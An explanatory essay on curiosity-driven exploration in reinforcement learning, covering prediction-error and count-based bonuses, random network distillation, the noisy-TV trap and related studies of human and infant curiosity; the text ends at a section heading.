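Dubey and Griffiths report experiments in which the relationship between curiosity and confidence changed with the environment, as they had predicted. This is better evidence for their theory than its fit with older results, which they designed it to explain.

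The obvious objection is that people are curious about magic tricks and extinct animals, which they will never need to respond to. Dubey and Griffiths describe human curiosity as the mechanism by which people approximate rational exploration, but don't claim that it is rational itself. An approximate mechanism will sometimes make people curious about useless things. That is a reasonable answer, but it means a few cases of useless curiosity can't refute the theory.

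### Bonuses as corrections

Lidayan and colleagues apply a similar idea to engineered bonuses. They divide the value of an agent's situation into the value of the information it has gathered and the "value of opportunity", which is what the situation would be worth if the agent had learned nothing. An agent can misjudge either value. Curiosity bonuses mostly correct for undervalued information, while rewards for getting closer to a known goal correct for undervalued opportunity.

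On this view, a bonus helps when what it measures tends to accompany real value. A bonus for surprise works when surprising events are worth learning from, but not when they are noise. A penalty for surprise would keep a driverless taxi away from erratic drivers, but it might also make the taxi detour around Times Square because the adverts there are unpredictable.

A bonus that is slightly wrong can still be harmless if it has a particular form. Choose any score φ for how desirable the agent's situation is, and let the bonus for each move be γ times the new score minus the old one. The total bonus over time is then

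(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(γφ₃ − φ₂) + … = −φ₀

because each later score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on the starting score, so it is the same for every way of behaving and cannot change which is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 for scores that depend on where the agent is. Lidayan and colleagues extended the proof to scores that also depend on everything the agent has seen, so the score can include the value of information. They also proved that no other form is safe in every problem. Any other bonus will, in some environment, make a worse way of learning look like the best one.

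With the two levers (and no discounting), the score could be 0.15 once the agent has tried the unknown lever and 0 before that, returning to 0 when the game ends. With two pulls left, an agent that looks one step ahead now values the unknown lever at 0.65 and the safe one at 0.6, so it tries the unknown lever. It loses the 0.15 on the last pull, whichever lever it chooses, so the two plans are still worth 1.3 and 1.2 in total. With only one pull left, the agent would gain and lose the 0.15 on the same pull, so it correctly chooses the safe lever.

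This result concerns the best way of learning over a whole lifetime. Ordinary training instead looks for the policy that earns the most in a single attempt, and for that case Lidayan and colleagues require a score that never falls and has an upper limit. Such a score must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on no policy can gain much from the bonus.

They tested this on a simulated car that must get out of a valley by first backing up the opposite slope. The car loses a point for every step until it reaches a flag or the attempt ends after 200 steps. When they rewarded it directly for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the flag, because it could collect more bonus by staying in the valley. When they used its greatest distance so far as the score, it learned to reach the flag sooner than it did with no bonus. All the experiments use small problems like this one, so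 they illustrate the theorems but don't show how much the method helps in complicated environments.

Singh and colleagues had already pointed out a limit of harmless bonuses, which is that leaving the best policy unchanged is of little use if the agent can't learn that policy. The box-opening agents needed a reward that lasted until the food arrived, because one that faded too early would have left them unprepared. The bird needed its bonus for its whole life, because its world model would never have led it to search the corridors properly.

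## How can a machine be rewarded for surprise?

The bird that searched three corridors for worms got a bonus based on a record of its recent moves. An agent that sees the world through a camera can't easily keep such a record, because it rarely receives exactly the same picture twice. But if it has a world model, a wrong prediction is another sign that something is new to it.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, turned this into a reward. His system has a controller, which chooses the actions, and a world model. As he restates the idea in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), they go round a loop:

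1. The world model takes the current observation and the chosen action, and predicts the next observation.
2. The agent acts.
3. The system compares the prediction with what the agent then observes, and gives the controller a reward that grows with the error.
4. Training corrects the world model, so that it would predict this outcome better next time.
5. Training also makes the controller more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. It goes back for more until the error has shrunk and the reward with it, and then it does better elsewhere.

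This reward is a prediction-error bonus. In its simplest form,

bonus = ‖ŝ − s‖²

where s is the next observation, written as a list of numbers, and ŝ is the world model's prediction of it. The double bars with the small 2 mean that the system takes the difference for each number, squares it and adds up the squares. Suppose that a chamber in the maze has a lamp of brightness 0.8, that the untrained model predicts 0, and that each visit corrects the prediction by half the error. The first visit earns 0.64, the second 0.16, the third 0.04 and the fourth 0.01. By then almost any unopened door is worth more. Schmidhuber describes the controller at this point as "bored".

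The controller is rewarded for the world model's errors, so the two have opposite goals. In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity*, Schmidhuber (2019) argues that a well-known family of image generators works on the same principle, with one network producing pictures that are hard for another to classify. In an exploring agent, the value of opening a door changes as the world model learns what is behind it, so the controller's estimates are always somewhat out of date.

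The scheme also assumes that the predictor will improve wherever its error is high, which Schmidhuber (2005) calls optimistic in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*. The assumption fails for a fair die or a television showing random noise. Even without chance events, what the agent has to predict matters a great deal.

### Leaves in a breeze

The obvious way to reward surprise is to have an agent predict the next image pixel by pixel and reward it for its errors, but this can keep it watching things that don't matter. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves make no difference to anything it does. Pixel error also weights every part of the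 image equally, so a thousand slightly misplaced leaf pixels can produce more error than a small key that has just appeared on the floor.

An earlier paper, *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (Stadie, Levine and Abbeel, 2015), had the agent predict a compressed version of the screen. On 7 of 14 Atari games, this agent learned faster than agents using three simpler ways of exploring. But a network trained to compress pictures has to keep whatever fills much of the picture, which may well be leaves.

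Pathak and colleagues instead keep only what the agent's own actions affect. They train one network on a kind of puzzle, in which it sees two successive screens and has to work out which action the agent took between them. To solve it, the network must summarise each screen as a list of features that reveal the action, such as the position of a wall that slides to the left when the agent turns right. Leaves are no help, so the network has no reason to include them. A second network, the world model, receives the features of the current screen and the action, and predicts the features of the next screen. The bonus is

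bonus = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the next screen, φ(s′) is its list of features, φ̂(s′) is the predicted list, and η is a number that the designer picks to set the size of the bonus.

The method may leave out too much. Pathak and colleagues want the features to cover things that the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. But the training only teaches the network to notice what helps identify the agent's last action, and an approaching car doesn't help with that until it hits something. For the same reason, the network could miss a switch that opens a door much later.

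The researchers tested the agent in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*, on a map of nine rooms with a vest hidden in one of them. Only finding the vest earned a reward, which was one point. When the agents started about 270 steps from the vest by the best route, the standard agent without a bonus never learned to reach it, while the agent curious about learned features reached it every time. An agent curious about pixels also succeeded. From 350 steps away, the pixel agent failed, and the agent with learned features got a perfect score in 66 per cent of its runs, probably two out of three, since there seem to have been only three runs of each method. The pixel agent also struggled when white noise filled 40 per cent of the picture, which did not hinder the agent with learned features. When the researchers replaced the bonus with random numbers, none of the agents found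 the vest, so the bonus was doing more than disrupting the agent's habits.

In *Super Mario Bros.* the agent received no points, only the bonus for surprise. It got through more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies on the way. Nothing rewarded it directly for surviving, but a player who dies early sees only the opening screens, which soon become predictable and earn little bonus. The agent got no further than a pit 38 per cent of the way through the level, which takes 15 to 20 exact key presses to cross. It always fell in, so it never learned that the level continued on the other side.

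An agent trained on curiosity can also get worse once little is left to surprise it. Pathak and colleagues took the policy that the agent had learned on the first level and ran it unchanged on the third, where it covered an average distance of 319. When they continued training it there on curiosity alone, the distance fell to 98. Their explanation is that the agent soon learned to predict everything up to a hard obstacle, so its bonus dropped almost to zero, and further training with so little reward gradually made its policy worse.

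### Playing without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the same kind of agent in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, again with no extrinsic reward. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it reveals information about the task. In *Breakout*, for example, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a reward of one for every moment alive is enough to produce a high score. With the signal hidden, dying was just another event that returned the agent to the familiar start of the game.

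The agents collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In *Mario*, with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, a curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When two curious agents played each other at *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that the game broke down. These results show that agents can learn real skills from surprise, although random play is a low standard, and longer rallies are a success only if the aim is to keep the ball in play.

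Burda and colleagues also compared several things an agent could predict. Predicting pixels worked badly everywhere. Predicting the features from Pathak's puzzle worked well, but so did predicting the output of an untrained network with random weights, and agents that did this beat random play in 70 per cent of the games. A random network turns each screen into a jumbled but consistent list of numbers, which helps because learned features keep changing while the agent is trying to predict them. When they moved agents from a daytime *Mario* level to a night-time one, only the learned features carried over.

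A curious agent can be good at raising a game's score without ever seeing it. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is because designers lay out their games to lead players from one new thing to the next, and put the points along the way. In *Breakout*, for example, hitting bricks earns points and also makes new patterns of bricks, while losing all one's lives restores a wall that the agent has seen many times. In a few games, among them *Atlantis* and *IceHockey*, a curious agent did worse than a random one, and the researchers attribute such failures partly to scores that have little to do with exploring.

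I think the explanation is right as far as it goes,

 but it runs together two features of games. One is that novelty lies where the points are. The other is that failure sends the player back to the start, which makes dying dull. The second feature could account for much of the result, since in many games simply staying alive brings in points. It is also the feature least likely to hold elsewhere. A robot that falls down the stairs doesn't reappear at the top, and the fall may be the most surprising thing that has happened to it all day.

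Some of the environments had no designed path through them. In one, a simulated four-legged robot on a track developed something like walking from curiosity alone, and in another, a robot learned to strike two balls with a paddle. This suggests that rewarding surprise has some use even without a designed path, if only because a robot that moves sees more than one that lies still. In games, curious agents may score well because designers put points where players will find new things. A direct test would keep a game's rules but move its points to the dullest places. If this explanation is right, curious agents should then score badly.

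### Counting what never repeats

The bonus for seldom-visited states, which helped the agent in the maze, ignores prediction. A common formula for it is

bonus = β / √n(s)

An agent can be given a bonus of β/√n(s) for visiting state s, where n(s) is the number of times it has visited that state and β sets the size of the bonus. With β at 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, a half on the fourth and a tenth on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, where the error in an average of n measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bonus therefore roughly tracks how unsure the agent should still be about that state. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) proves that methods of this type learn efficiently when the agent can count its states.

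Exact pictures rarely repeat, so nearly every count is 1. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Marc Bellemare and colleagues instead train a model to estimate how probable each screen is, given the screens so far, and measure how much the estimate rises after one more sighting. If it rises from 2 in 100 to 3 in 101, as it would if the agent had seen the screen twice in 100 looks, the screen gets a "pseudo-count" of 2, even if that exact picture has never appeared before. A screen that resembles many earlier ones gets a high pseudo-count. Later versions count features instead of whole screens, and *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that puts the result into the same square-root formula.

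### Predicting a random network

Pseudo-counts are hard to compute for large numbers of games running in parallel. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, get a similar measure of familiarity from a prediction problem that they make up. They take a network with random weights, the target, and never change it. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens that the agent meets. The bonus is the predictor's error:

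bonus = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖²

where x is the screen, f(x) is the list of numbers that the target produces from it, f̂(x; θ) is the predictor's attempt at the same list, and θ stands for the predictor's weights, the only part that training changes. On familiar kinds of screen the predictor has had practice and the error is small. On a new kind it is large.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" first tested the idea on handwritten digits. It trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit, and then measured the predictor's error on new images of that other digit. The more examples the predictor had seen, the smaller its error. Ordinary training did not generalise so far that the predictor copied the target on every possible image, which answers the objection that a good enough predictor might do so and leave nothing looking new.

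The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so there is one right answer to predict, unlike with a die roll. But learning to predict that output teaches the predictor nothing about keys or doors, whereas Schmidhuber's agent ends up with a better model of its surroundings. Of the bonuses described here, this one is furthest from a reward for finding things out. It measures unfamiliarity, and any knowledge the agent gains comes from what it does in unfamiliar places.

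The famous test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must get past deadly obstacles to reach keys and doors, with long stretches between rewards. Burda and colleagues kept separate estimates of future points and future bonus. The estimate of points stopped at "game over", but the estimate of bonus carried on into the next game. To explain why, they describe a player considering a risky jump towards a suspected secret room. If a game over ended her chance to discover anything more, she might be too cautious to jump. The estimate of points has to stop because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and do it again.

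With the bonus alone, agents found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. The table gives average scores at the end of training for agents that also received points. The middle column is for agents whose bonus came from predicting the next screen's random features, as in the study of 54 environments.

| Game | Random-network bonus | Next-screen bonus | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
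| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The bonus made a large difference in three of the six games, and in *Private Eye* the agent still scored far below a human player. Training took about two billion frames, more than a year of play at normal speed. The next-screen agent did badly in *Montezuma's Revenge* because it kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent could never predict which side of the boundary it would land on.

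Once the random-network agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and passing between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suspect that these moments stayed unfamiliar because they are hard to reach and survive. The agent also seldom finished the first level. The last room is behind two locked doors, and the level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once. The player must therefore walk past easy doors to save two keys for the end, but opening an easy door gives points and novelty immediately. The bonus rewards the next new thing and involves no planning, so it can't replace an agent that works out what information will be worth later.

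Some of the improvement also came from the agents that the bonuses were attached to. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several bonuses to the same strong learning agent and tuned them all on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Every bonus did better than its inventors had reported, and the older pseudo-counts reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames, matching the newer methods. However, the comparison did not treat points and bonus separately, which had mattered a lot for random network distillation. On most other Atari games, the bonuses gave no clear advantage over occasional random moves.

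### After Montezuma

Later systems have beaten these scores. Go-Explore, a system from Uber's AI laboratory, averaged over 43,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2019. It kept an archive of the places it had reached, then returned to a promising one and explored from there, so it didn't have to find the way again each time. The original version returned by restoring saved states of the game, which isn't possible in the real world. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first system to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. Its exploration bonus still used random network distillation, combined with a reward for variety within a single game, and it learned when to explore and when to go for points.

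Researchers were still correcting flaws in the random-network bonus in 2025. Two equally new screens can start with very different errors because the target's weights are random, and the agent then favours one for no good reason. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the target's fixed output with samples from a normal distribution, so that researchers can calculate how the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. The calculation treats the targets for different screens as independent. As noted in the paper, they are not independent in practice, because networks tend to give similar outputs for similar screens.

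## Why do curious agents get stuck on noise, and do people?

A prediction-error bonus fades only if the agent's predictions improve, and some things never become more predictable. The standard example is the noisy TV, which shows endless random images and traps an agent rewarded for surprise. Each image is as unexpected as the last, so the agent can keep earning its bonus without exploring further. Three boxes, each with a coin inside, show how this happens.

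### Three boxes

Box A holds a coin that the agent knows to be fair. Box B holds a coin with either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. Box C holds a coin of unknown bias, whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent has no reason at first to favour any value. The agent may toss any of the coins as often as it likes. Its reward for each toss is

surprise = log₂(1/p)

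where p is the probability that it gave to the result before the toss.

The first toss from any box earns one bit, because heads and tails are equally likely as far as the agent knows. Every later toss from box A also earns one bit, as with the fair die. Box B is like the sealed envelope, because the first toss shows which coin it is and later tosses earn nothing.

In box C the agent learns gradually. After h heads in n tosses, it should estimate the probability of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2), so a head on the first toss raises its estimate from a half to two thirds. The average surprise falls to 0.92 bits on the second toss, 0.87 on the third and 0.78 on the eleventh. Once the agent knows the bias, the only surprise left comes from the coin's randomness. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten averages 0.47 bits per toss, and one that is nearly fair averages almost 1. Averaged over every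 possible bias, surprise approaches 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits.

After a hundred tosses from each box, the agent has collected 100 bits of surprise from A, about 75 from C and 1 from B. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore ends up choosing box A, the only one it could learn nothing from.

Squared error, which most engineered bonuses use, ranks the boxes in the same order. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for the fair coin is always 0.5, so every toss earns 0.25. Box B earns 0.25 once and then nothing, and box C's reward falls from 0.25 to an average of about 0.17. Burda and colleagues point out that when outcomes are random, even an agent with a perfect world model expects a reward equal to the outcomes' average surprise, so it will seek out whatever is most random.

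### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues did not see this happen in their experiments on games, so they built a simulated maze of nine rooms to test it. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got one point for reaching it. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Agents without a bonus never found the goal, while agents with a surprise bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent another action that changed the channel at random.

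The television "drastically" slowed learning in both kinds of agent Burda and colleagues tested, one that predicted features learned from its own actions and one that predicted the output of a random network. Their paper plots the delay as learning curves but gives no single number for it. With enough training, the agents sometimes did learn to reach the goal consistently, presumably because some of them came across it often enough for its reward to outweigh the curiosity bonus.

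Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, describe the same experiment more strongly, saying that the agent learns to switch channels "forever". They call this "couch-potato" behaviour, and they found a version of it without adding a television. Their agents searched randomly generated mazes for a goal worth ten points. They had two minutes to reach it as many times as they could. The simulator also gives agents a gadget they can fire, though the gadget was useless for this task. The agent with Pathak's surprise bonus learned to keep firing it until it ran out of ammunition.

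The damage was clearest when the researchers removed the points and measured how much of the maze each agent covered. The curious agent scored 72, while an agent with neither points nor a bonus scored 191. Taking away the gadget hardly helped the curious agent, which then scored 87 to the other agent's 217. Based on videos, Savinov and colleagues suspect that the curious agent stayed close to walls with varied textures because a small movement there changes most of what it sees.

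Curious agents can also get stuck on events that aren't random, such as the result of firing at a wall. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, say that this result should be predictable in theory, but that predicting it seems to need a deeper knowledge of physics than the agent has. Burda and colleagues had also warned that an agent with a weak predictor, or one that can't see everything relevant, can get stuck just as it would watching a truly random screen. The two cases may look the same to the agent, because its prediction errors stay high in both, however long it watches.

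### Noise that is always there and noise on demand

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the problem a formal definition. They split the agent's next observation into two parts,

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

where s′ is the next state of the environment, a is the agent's action, g(s′, a) is the part of the observation that follows from them, and ε is noise that has nothing to do with how the environment works. An agent can learn g but not ε. As ε gets larger, it accounts for more of the prediction error, and so for more of the bonus.

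Hou and colleagues divide ε into state noise, where the television is already on, and action-triggered noise, where the agent turns it on by pressing a button. The distinction matters because noise changes what an agent chooses only if some choices bring more of it than others. A flickering wall can attract the agent to one room, but static that covers part of its view everywhere doesn't favor any place, though it may mask the smaller surprises that would have led the agent to new places. A remote control is the most convenient source of noise because the agent can use it anywhere.

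Savinov and colleagues tested static and a remote control by filling the lower right quarter of the agent's view with random images. In one version, fresh static appeared at every step whatever the agent did. In another, the static changed only when the agent used a special action. In a third, that action brought up a random picture from a fixed set of 3, 10 or 30 animals. The table shows average points over 30 runs in mazes where the agent never started in the same room as the goal. The agent in the last row got a bonus for covering new floor, calculated from its true position, which the other agents could not use.

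| Agent | No images | Constant static | Static on demand | 3 animals on demand | 30 animals on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Surprise bonus | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Bonus for new floor | 54.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 36.3 |

The bonus for new floor does not depend on the images, yet the agent that received it lost about a third of its points. Part of the harm therefore had nothing to do with curiosity, and probably came from having to steer with a quarter of the view filled with irrelevant images. A fairer test of the surprise bonus compares the agent that had it with the agent that had no bonus. Without images, the curious agent was 2.6 points ahead. It fell behind in every version with images, by 2.7 points with either constant static or three animals, and by 0.4 with static on demand. Scores varied a lot between runs, so the exact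 order of these gaps means little, but the bonus went from helping slightly to doing harm.

Constant static did as much harm as anything the agent could trigger. This is surprising because the static gave the agent no reason to prefer one place to another, and because Pathak's learned features are supposed to leave out whatever the agent can't affect. In Pathak's own experiment, white noise over 40 per cent of the picture had not hindered the same kind of agent. That experiment used a single fixed map, whereas Savinov and colleagues trained on hundreds of different mazes, which may have made the useful features harder to separate from the noise.

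Learned features have a more basic weakness when the agent triggers the noise itself. They keep whatever reveals the agent's last action, and a new picture on the television is strong evidence that the agent just pressed the button. The learned features therefore probably still include the television, and the next picture is as hard to predict as before.

Hou and colleagues found a much larger effect with a version of the simulated car in the valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited. An agent with a prediction-error bonus on learned features visited 91 per cent of them. The researchers then added a control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers, and the same kind of agent visited only 13 per cent. An agent rewarded for unfamiliarity, by random network distillation, fell from 46 per cent to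 28. Some loss was unavoidable, because even an agent that used the extra control only by accident would have spent time with the car frozen. But the first agent lost far more than the second, as one would expect if it had learned to use the control on purpose.

Agents with better learning systems still get stuck on noise. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested several exploration bonuses on the same modern agent, which plans with a learned world model, in small grid worlds with locked doors and keys. When they added a noisy TV that responded to the agent's actions, success fell to almost zero for every bonus except those based on disagreement between several models, one of the proposed cures.

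### New without being random

Static is both random and new, so the two properties are easy to confuse. Savinov and Lillicrap describe a television that has a limited number of channels and switches between them at random. After a while the agent has seen every show, so nothing on the screen is new, but it still can't predict which show comes next. It therefore keeps earning a bonus for surprise after a bonus for novelty would have run out.

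A screen that counts the seconds since the agent was switched on keeps showing new but predictable numbers. The agent has never seen 86,401 before, yet anyone who can count can predict it. An agent rewarded for surprise would lose interest once it had learned the pattern. An agent rewarded for finding exact pictures it had rarely seen could stay forever. If the bonus treated similar pictures alike, it would probably fade as the numbers came to look familiar, and holding the agent's attention would take more varied images, such as a film archive that never repeats.

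A large collection of photographs comes close to this. In another test, Hou and colleagues had agents explore a three-room maze with no other task, and replaced the agent's view with a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. Bonuses that compare the current view with remembered ones did worse with the photographs. The researchers think this is because the agent has to collect a great many photographs before its memory is varied enough for the next one to look familiar. That would take a few presses of the button with three animals, but it would never happen with an endless archive.

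It is less obvious that an agent watching the archive has gone wrong, because the archive, unlike static, might teach it a great deal about the world outside the maze. Lidayan and colleagues would value what the agent learns from television only if it helped with the task. They would give some value to finding an empty part of the maze, because that leaves a smaller area to search. This standard suits a designer who wants the agent to find the exit, but it would also give no value to most of what people learn about dinosaurs.

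### Infants who look away

People don't usually stare at static, and even infants turn away from some unpredictable things. In two experiments reported in *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed sequences of events to infants of seven and eight months. They used a model of an ideal learner to calculate each event's probability, and defined the event's complexity, or surprise, as the negative logarithm of that probability. Infants were most likely to look away when an event's complexity was very low or very high. An agent rewarded for surprise would have looked longest at the most complex events.

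Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants try to take in information at a moderate rate, and so avoid wasting effort on what they already know or can't know. That would protect them from a screen of static, where every image is extremely improbable. It might not protect them from box A, because a fair coin gives only one bit per toss, which is moderate, and there is nothing to learn from it. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has a bias that is easy to learn, but its rare tail carries 6.6 bits. An infant who followed this rule strictly might turn away from the tail and keep watching the fair coin. The experiments measured how surprising single events were, which is only a rough guide to whether their source can be learned.

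### Activities that cannot be learned

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested unlearnable material more directly. They let people choose freely among several learning activities, one of which could not be learned. They considered two simple signals that people might use to choose, percent correct (how often a person gets the answer right) and learning progress (how fast that percentage is improving).

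Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone can play three guessing games, each with two possible answers. She gets 95 per cent right in the easy game from the start. In the hard game she climbs from 50 per cent to 75 over an hour, and in the random game she stays at 50. If she preferred games she was good at, she would avoid the random game but also give up on the hard one, because she scores the same in both at first. If she preferred games in which she was improving, she would choose the hard one and leave the other two. She would still have to play the random game for a while to find out that she wasn't improving.

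Ten and colleagues report evidence that people do use signals of this kind. They describe the signals as low-effort rules of thumb that stop people "laboring in vain on unlearnable activities" but still encourage them to take on difficult ones they can learn. Hou and colleagues cite this result as the inspiration for their own bonus and conclude that a strategy based on learning progress is naturally robust to noisy televisions.

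Other experiments support the idea that learning progress drives curiosity. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let participants move between environments that each contained a noisy but learnable sequence of events. Participants were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. When they moved, they tended to go where they expected to learn more, and how new an environment looked also influenced their choice.

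Young children behave similarly. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), the same group watched 102 four-year-olds play a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding. Each character followed a predictable pattern with some noise, and the children could switch characters whenever they liked. They preferred characters that were newer and offered more learning progress, and those who gave more weight to learning progress also learned better.

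All the sequences in these two studies were learnable, so the results show that progress keeps people interested, but not how quickly they give up on pure noise. The results also show that noise alone doesn't put people off, which matters because nearly every real pattern is somewhat noisy. People would probably stay interested in Box C for too long if they judged it only by how often they guessed wrong.

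### The pull of a random place

The evidence that people fall into the trap comes from a different kind of task. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Modirshanechi, Gerstner and colleagues had participants search for rare rewards in an environment that took several steps to cross and had one random part. Participants who had already found a reward but were optimistic about finding a better one kept going back to the random part.

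Attraction to the random part could be sensible for optimistic participants, because a better reward might have been hidden there. The researchers therefore varied how optimistic participants were. Less optimistic participants were less attracted to the random part, as expected if they were looking for a better reward. But some attraction remained even when there was no better reward to find. This remaining attraction is the behavior in these experiments most like watching a noisy TV.

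The researchers also found that a desire for novelty predicted participants' exploration more accurately than a desire for information gain or for surprise. Novelty can explain why a random place is attractive without assuming that people enjoy randomness. For example, a corridor might have five rooms and a random door that leads to any of fifty others. After a hundred visits to the corridor's rooms and a hundred trips through the door, someone has seen each corridor room about twenty times and each of the other fifty about twice. If the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times a room has been seen, a corridor room gets a bonus of 0.22 and a room behind the door gets 0.71. The random part stays attractive for longer because it takes longer to get to know. Its attraction would fade once the visitor knew all fifty rooms well, whereas an agent rewarded for surprise would keep going through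 the door.

An earlier experiment, *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), also suggests that surprise plays a different role in people. It analysed the choices and brain responses of 12 volunteers in their twenties as they made sequences of decisions. The results suggest that people use novelty to decide where to explore, and surprise to quickly correct their picture of the world and their habits. Schmidhuber's system uses prediction error for both purposes. If people separate novelty from surprise, they can learn from a surprising event without wanting another one. With so few volunteers, this is a plausible idea rather than an established fact.

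This seems to conflict with Ten's finding that learning progress guides people, but the tasks differ. Someone who stays with an unlearnable guessing game mostly gets more wrong answers, whereas someone who returns to a random place may see something unfamiliar. Poli's participants responded to both novelty and progress, so most people are probably motivated by both. People also bring prior knowledge to these experiments. An adult recognises static at once and knows that an hour of it will be like the first minute, while the agents in the mazes had to learn this from scratch, and some still had not after 20 million steps.

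People therefore seem to resist pure randomness fairly well, but they seem less able to resist places that are random but varied. If novelty attracts them, they should find it harder to leave an endless supply of new things than a fair coin or a screen of static. None of these experiments offered such a supply, and a short laboratory session would be a poor way to measure how long people would stay.

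## Does rewarding learning instead of surprise solve the problem?

People who like activities they are getting better at are less likely to keep watching static, because nobody gets better at predicting it. Engineers have tried to get the same effect in machines by rewarding an agent for what it learns from an observation, not for how surprising the observation was.

The theoretical ideal is information gain, which is how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. An agent has to choose its action before it sees the result, so it needs the average over all the results it might see. Joseph and colleagues trace this average, the expected information gain, to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley on how much an experiment can teach. It is

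expected information gain = H(θ) − average of H(θ | x)

where θ stands for the unknown facts about how the world works, such as the bias of a coin, and x is the observation. H(θ) is the agent's uncertainty about θ now, and H(θ | x) is its uncertainty after seeing x. The following formula gives the same number and is often easier to use:

expected information gain = H(x) − average of H(x | θ)

H(x) is the average surprise the agent expects. H(x | θ) is the surprise it would still expect if it already knew θ, which is the part due to chance. The difference between them is the part that learning could remove.

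### What each box can teach

In box A, the agent knows that the coin is fair. A toss brings one bit of surprise on average, all of it due to chance, so the agent learns 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The first toss from box B also brings one bit of surprise, but an agent that knew which coin was inside would expect none. The agent learns 1 − 0 = 1 bit from that toss and nothing from later ones. In box C, an agent that knew the bias would still expect about 0.72 bits of surprise per toss, averaged over the possible biases. The agent learns 1 − 0.72, or about 0.28 bits, from the first toss, 0.20 from the second, 0.15 from the third and 0.06 from the eleventh.

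After a hundred tosses from each box, the agent has gained no information from A, 1 bit from B and about 2.7 bits from C. Its surprise over the same tosses was 100 bits for A, 1 bit for B and about 75 bits for C. An agent that always chose the most informative toss would go to B once, then to C, and never to A. Tosses from C always give some information, because the bias could be any number from 0 to 1 and the agent can always estimate it more precisely. But each further bit requires about four times as many tosses in total.

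So in theory noise stops being rewarding, although this depends on what the agent already knows and which explanations it can consider. An agent that had to find out whether the coin in box A was fair would start in the same position as with box C, and would spend a while on A before losing interest. An agent that could consider only how biased a coin was would soon lose interest in a machine that produced heads and tails equally often by a hidden rule, even a simple one.

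Designers often reward the agent afterwards, for how far an observation moved its beliefs. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = average of log₂(new belief ÷ old belief)

where the average is weighted by the new beliefs. After a head from box C, a bias of 0.9 is 1.8 times as likely as before and a bias of 0.1 is 0.2 times as likely, and the average again comes to 0.28 bits. Averaged over everything the agent might see, D equals the expected information gain. On a single occasion, however, D can be large even though uncertainty has gone up. Evidence that takes an agent from 90 per cent confidence in one of two hypotheses to an even split moves its beliefs by 0.74 bits and leaves it less certain than it was.

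A coin has one unknown number, but a neural network used as a world model may have millions of weights. Nobody can calculate how likely every combination of weights is, so every practical method replaces information gain with something easier to compute.

### A margin of error for every weight

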